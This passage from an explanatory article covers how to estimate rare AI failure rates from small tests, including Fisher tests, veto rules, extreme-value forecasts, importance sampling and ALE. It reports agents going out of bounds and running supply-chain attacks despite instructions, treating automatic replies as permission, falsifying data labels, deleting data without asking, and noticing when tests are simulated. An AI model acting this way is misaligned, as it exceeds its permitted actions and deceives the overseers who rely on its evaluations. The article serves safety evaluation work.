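This doesn't conflict with the claim that one failure refutes "never". Both rates in each row already allow for failures, so seeing one can't rule out either. Kaur warns against mixing the question of whether a model is capable of something with the question of how often it does it. One failure can look about 18 times as informative as a clean benchmark if you compare its factor of 1/ε on the first question with the clean result's effect on the estimated rate, but that comparison is invalid. When Kaur scores both results on the question about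 rates, for 520 prompts and a higher rate of 0.1%, the failure is 1.7 times as informative.

### One failure against none

If system A failed severely once on 50 items and system B did not, the result is no evidence of a difference in safety, because two equally safe systems with one failure between them would also split one against none. With 50 items each, if one system has no failures, the other needs six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without relying on the bell curve. Five failures against none gives a p-value of 0.056. If the better system has one failure, the other needs eight.

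A system would need a severe failure rate of 12% to average six failures in 50 runs. Failure counts from a small test will therefore almost never show which of two good systems is safer, so a team choosing between them should instead compare the records of the failures or the safeguards around the systems.

If two systems have equal numbers of runs and failures are rare, the reasoning behind the sign test applies, so showing a difference between them takes at least six failures against none, whether there are 50 runs or 50,000. More runs help only by giving failures more chances to occur.

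In the July incident, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as a significant difference. But the p-value isn't very reliable here, because the test assumes independent runs and some of the agents were using what others had left behind.

In a larger comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, produce the next step in a simulated workspace. OpenAI counted 73 flags of severity 3 or more for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. Severity 3 covers actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 comparisons. But the rates are only 0.135%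 and 0.063%, so in a random sample of 50 of these tasks, both models would most likely have had no such flags.

### A veto on any failure

Some harms are so bad that it seems natural to reject any system that has caused one in a test. This rule is workable if every system takes the same fixed test under the same conditions. But if developers decide how much to test, the rule gives them a reason to test less.

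Suppose two systems fail severely on 0.1% of uses. One developer tests its system 50 times and has a 95% chance of seeing no severe failure. The other tests 5,000 times and has a 0.7% chance. A rule that rejects any system after one observed severe failure would nearly always reject the second system and pass the first, although they are equally dangerous and the second developer knows far more about its system. The rule also gives developers a reason to define severe failure narrowly and to avoid monitoring their test machines closely. AISI found its incident only because its security team was watching network traffic.

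A fairer rule sets the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs in advance. As with dangerous capabilities, showing a rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure or 473 with at most one. For harms where even one failure in 473 runs is unacceptable, the developer should stop at the first failure, but the stop needn't be permanent. AISI halted its evaluations because of one run, before anyone had calculated a rate. An hour's delay did little harm, and continuing might have put more people at risk.

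Deciding when to resume is harder. If a system failed once on 50 items and its true failure rate is 2%, a second 50-item test will show no failures 36% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes 149 runs without a failure to reduce that chance below 5%, or about 5,900 if the true rate was at the lower limit of 0.05%. Rerunning the item that failed takes far fewer runs if the failure recurs often. If that item failed 30% of the time before the repair, nine runs without a failure are enough, though they show only that the repair worked on that item.

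If a person has confirmed the failure, it shows that the system can fail this way under conditions like the test's, and it refutes any safety argument that assumed otherwise. But one failure in a 50-item test gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since the highest plausible rate is about 200 times the lowest. It also isn't enough to rank the system against one that had no failures. Whether ordinary users would encounter the failure depends on how closely their conditions resemble the test's.

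### From one failure to a rate

To measure the rate, evaluators need to recreate the situation many times in a place where the agent can't hurt anyone. AISI built such a test from recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, and used it on GPT-6 Astra before its release. The agent gets a cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve. Other language models simulate the reply to every command, and the agent can't reach any real network, but internet access appears to be on by accident.

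OpenAI published the counts for two versions of the instructions.

| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Runs | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet not mentioned | 499 | 60 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Internet access more explicitly disallowed | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The clearer instructions reduced the rate by a factor of about 30. This supports the view that unclear instructions contributed to the July incident, although Astra was not one of the two models involved. The instructions didn't eliminate the behaviour, and at a rate of 0.4%, a test of 50 runs would miss it 82% of the time.

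On 28 September AISI published a comparison with earlier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. It gives no counts, but if Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals would then be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference would be significant at the 1% level. With 480 runs each, the intervals would be 25% to 33% and 4% to 9%. If the runs were independent, Astra's rate is higher in both cases, but the size of the gap is much less certain with 48 runs each.

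If GPT-5.5 had no failures in 48 runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 6%, so it might be no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had none in 480 runs, the bound would be 0.6%. Publishing the counts would let readers calculate the bound.

Astra's rate was thus 12% in one set of published figures and 29% in another, and neither number is a fixed property of the model. A different mix of scenarios or a different definition of an attack could explain the difference.

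The ranking of the two OpenAI models also depends on the kind of failure. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated attacks but had about half as many severe flags on OpenAI's coding tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found an even larger gap in Astra's favour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A test of 50 runs would almost certainly have caught GPT-5.6 Sol falsifying labels, but would have had a 92% chance of missing Astra's failures.

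Simulation makes this many runs possible, but a model may act differently if it thinks its environment is simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the environment. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 12% would be much weaker evidence about real networks. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

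Some of the behaviour is hard to classify as a failure or a success. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. In a simple count of attacks, an agent that asks first looks the same as one that doesn't, though a human supervisor could have stopped the one that asked by saying no.

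A test built from past incidents can only measure how often known failures recur. AISI considers such tests valuable and thinks it can expand them substantially. But it says evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

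## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test: forecasts from small samples

A model may fail on one prompt once in 50 attempts and on another once in a million. If it attempts each prompt once, it will probably pass both, so a pass-or-fail score won't show that the first is riskier. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability of a bad output for each prompt, then used the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger set.

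An evaluator can measure this probability by sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting the bad ones. If the bad output is one particular text, it is faster to multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of that text. This gives the exact chance that the model will write it, even if the chance is one in a billion.

### A forecast from the ten highest probabilities

Suppose an evaluator has measured these probabilities for 1,000 prompts. The method uses only the ten highest. The highest marks the top 0.1% of prompts, and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.

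The evaluator converts each of the ten probabilities, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The evaluator then plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fits a straight line to the ten points by least squares. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 predicts the score of the worst prompt in 100,000. The inverse formula, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), turns that score back into a probability.

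If the line on this plot is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the line passes through the tenth highest probability, 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the highest, 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the forecast is based on the assumption that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

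| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a bad output | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^−3 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | 10^−2.25 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | 10^−1.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | 10^−1.27 |

The worst prompt in the test would cause a bad output once in 1,000 attempts, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 20 in 1,000.

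The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of curve. If that curve is the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel is the right choice, or that the top ten prompts out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail.

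Ten points also leave the slope uncertain, with a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In the example, the worst of 100,000 prompts has a probability of 4% instead of 2% if the score rises a third faster than the fitted line, and 0.9% if it rises a third slower.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose probability of a bad output, p, exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one bad output when users send each prompt once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all the prompts. This chance can be high even if p is low for every prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

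### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base versions of both, and measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer per substance. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this by fitting a line to the top ten scores and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

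| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad output in 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the harmful answer, because the probabilities of the full answer were mostly too small to cross any threshold.

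For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the typical error was a factor of 47, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, and those from the bell curve were too low 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

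The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. With 50 prompts, the error would probably be larger than with 100, because the ten highest probabilities would be the top fifth of the set and give little information about the extremes.

Counting only a fixed answer as a failure misses responses that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a relevant key word. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when they used the highest probability in the test set as the forecast. But the experiment took at least a million responses. At 100 responses per prompt, even a test set of 100 prompts needs 10,000.

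They also tried the method on ordinary instructions with no attacker involved. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each set made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or similar answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

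All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who change their methods. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for prompt sets up to about 900 times as large as the test set. They think the line can be extended to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this.

### Drawing from a version that fails more often

The forecast needs a probability for each prompt, and counting failures is a slow way to get it when failures are rare. Importance sampling is faster. The evaluator draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration:

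weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the altered one

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed answers, divided by the number of draws.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the altered version fails 1 time in 10. If the altered version makes every kind of failure 1,000 times as likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. Fifty draws give about five failures, and the estimate is 5 × (1/1,000)/50, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is √(0.9/(50 × 0.1)), or 42%. Plain sampling would need about 56,000 draws for the same precision.

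With exactly five failures, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 failures per 10,000 answers. Fifty answers from the original model with no failures would only show that its failure rate was probably below 580 per 10,000.

### How unequal weights ruin the estimate

In the example, the alteration made every kind of failure more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that the original model has two kinds of failure, A and B, each with a rate of 1 in 20,000. The altered version produces A once in 10 answers and B once in 1,000. An A failure then has a weight of 0.0005, and a B failure has a weight of 0.05, a hundred times as much.

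Fifty draws have a 95% chance of including no B. With five As and no B, the estimate is 0.5 in 10,000, half the true rate. If one B turns up, the estimate jumps to 10.5 in 10,000, more than ten times the true rate. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel over many repetitions, but a single run will nearly always give a wrong answer.

An evaluator can detect only one of these errors from the weights. If one failure supplies 95% of the total, the evaluator can see that the estimate is unreliable. But when B is missing, all the weights are equal and the result looks precise. If the altered version can never produce B, the estimate stays at half the true rate no matter how many answers the evaluator draws.

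Both problems appear in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write more secure code, then estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. For one task, direct counting gave a failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. None of the failing programs counted appeared among the altered model's failures, and two estimates by importance sampling were 60 to 80 times too low. For another task, one heavily weighted failure made an estimate 11 times too high, though the direct count used for comparison included only five failures.

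### Estimates for harmful answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure harmful answers from five open models. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any special attack. The table shows what share of requests got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely token, and what share got at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 sampled.

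| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the language model that graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would still be recorded as having at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes, so some of these failures may not be real.

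They then altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, and weighted the results to correct for the change. To avoid missing kinds of failure, they adjusted the altered model so that it could still produce any answer the original could. With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 draws from the original model. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws, compared with a thousand times fewer in the worked example, where all the weights were equal.

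The agreement is weakest as evidence for very rare failures, where the method is most useful. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain draws contain only one failure on average, so the measured rate used to check the forecast is very uncertain. The published comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harmful answers. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the worst rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the increase somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large. So even a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor predictor of the rate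 for another wording of the same request.

They also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. A random split would also put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

### Following the failure rate back down

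Reichherzer and colleagues proposed a different way to use an altered model, called ALE. Safety training changes the probabilities a model gives to each token. ALE reverses that change in steps, continuing past the model as it was before safety training, until failures are common enough to count. It then measures how fast the failure rate falls with each step back toward the safety-trained model, and extends that trend to estimate the safety-trained model's failure rate.

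In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at a point 5.5 steps from the trained model. The estimate for the trained model depends heavily on how fast the failure rate falls with each step. If it fell by a factor of 4 per step, the trained model's rate would be 12% divided by 4^5.5, or about 6 in 100,000. A factor of 3 would give 29 in 100,000, and a factor of 5 would give about 2 in 100,000.

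ALE gets the slope from the same 1,024 answers. It calculates how quickly each failed answer's probability changes with the steps, and the average over the failed answers is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. ALE also chooses where to measure without grading any answers, based on how far the altered model's output has moved from the original's.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. On short pieces of code, importance sampling with a carefully chosen altered model was more accurate, with a typical error of 19% compared with 36% for ALE, but it needed four times as many graded answers. On longer functions, where failures took several forms, ALE avoided most of the huge errors that importance sampling made. ALE's worst estimates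 were too high by a factor of five and too low by a factor of eight.

ALE works only if the trend stays straight all the way back to the unaltered model, but it doesn't require the altered model to show every kind of failure in the right proportion. As a cross-check, Reichherzer and colleagues also report the importance-sampling estimate from the same answers. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning that at least one may be wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

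### Splitting one rare event into several steps

Another group of methods focuses on answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the original model to write all the text, so evaluators don't need to build an altered version. The software pauses at several points, sorts the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure, then makes extra copies of those that look most likely to fail and drops some of the others.

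Suppose 50 unfinished answers each start with a weight of 1/50, and two of them look likely to fail. The software can continue 25 copies of those two and 25 of the other 48. The 25 copies of the two suspect answers share their total weight of 0.04 equally, so each gets 0.04/25, or 0.0016. If five of these copies fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0016, or 0.8%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software sorts the answers, although bad sorting leaves it noisy. The evaluator can also change the definition of failure afterward and reuse the same answers, whereas an altered model built for one kind of failure may miss another.

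*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics. The software repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It tends to keep endings that bring the answer closer to the behaviour of interest, then reweights the answers to match how often the model would normally produce them. The test measured how often TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, produced stories that were very hard to read.

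The method generated as much text as about 4 million ordinary stories and estimated probabilities far lower than direct sampling could with that amount. The most extreme estimates still changed when the researchers doubled the length of the procedure, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. Readability also suits the method because it rises gradually. A deleted database gives no such gradual signal, and Dorman and colleagues say that such sparse events need a substitute measure that rises as the event gets closer.

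Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a chance of one in a billion might consist of nine steps with a chance of one in ten each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied it to tiny models with one, two or four layers to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no example and gave an estimate of zero.

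Multilevel splitting generally did better when the scoring penalized estimates that were too low about as much as estimates that were too high. When the scoring penalized low estimates much more, a method that tends to overestimate could do better. If a failure is severe, an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system, so an evaluator may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

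### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

A developer needs an example of a failure to repair it, and can find one without knowing how often the failure happens. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show how different finding failures is from estimating how often they happen. They gave two open models 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, first collecting five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150.

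| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 | 214 |

Thirty times as many responses hardly changed the overall failure rate, but they exposed hundreds of prompts that had looked safe.

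Running every such prompt 150 more times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which were most likely to fail. It used only the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five responses to other prompts. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts ranked in the top tenth failed in the longer run, compared with about 79 expected from a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 1.9 times as many failures as a random tenth. A much simpler rule, which picked the prompts most similar to those that had already failed, did nearly as well for both models.

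Some of these failures may be mistakes by the automated grader, which agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 responses checked. With 150 attempts per prompt, even a low rate of false flags can produce some false failures.

The success rate of a targeted search is not the failure rate in use. For Qwen, 41% of the prompts in the top tenth eventually failed, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed at first. To estimate the overall figure without testing every prompt, the evaluator must also test a random sample of the lower-ranked prompts, of which 13% failed, and weight the two groups by size: 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 13% is about 16%. This 16% is the share of prompts that failed at least once in 150 responses, not the share of responses that failed.

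If a search generates new prompts instead of choosing from a list, the evaluator usually has no such weights. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, and can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong prompts.

Forecasts can help direct the search for rare failures. Jones and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model with spending it on fewer prompts from an expensive one. Their forecasts of which option was better were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

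### Small models and current ones

Most of this work used small models, because researchers needed millions of plain samples to check their estimates.

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Harmful information and power-seeking answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Hard-to-read stories and unusually likely or unlikely text |
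| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | Harmful answers, flattery and invented facts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one, two or four layers | A chosen token |
| Broadwater and Broadwater | Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B | Unsafe responses |
| Liu and colleagues | Small models and modern large ones | Safety-related failures |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code |

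The Claude models were leading commercial systems when Jones and colleagues tested them, but they date from 2024. Importance sampling and ALE also require access to a model's weights or its full token probabilities. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators of commercial systems usually don't.

Long answers also make importance sampling difficult, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered version makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 1 in 21,000. If it makes each token 1.5% more likely, the weight is about 1 in 2.9 million, so a failure in the first case would count about 140 times as much as one in the second. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the altered version write only the beginning of an answer, so that the remaining tokens don't affect the weight.

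An agent that deletes a database may first write many thousands of tokens and read the results of dozens of commands. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns, but they did not test either extension.
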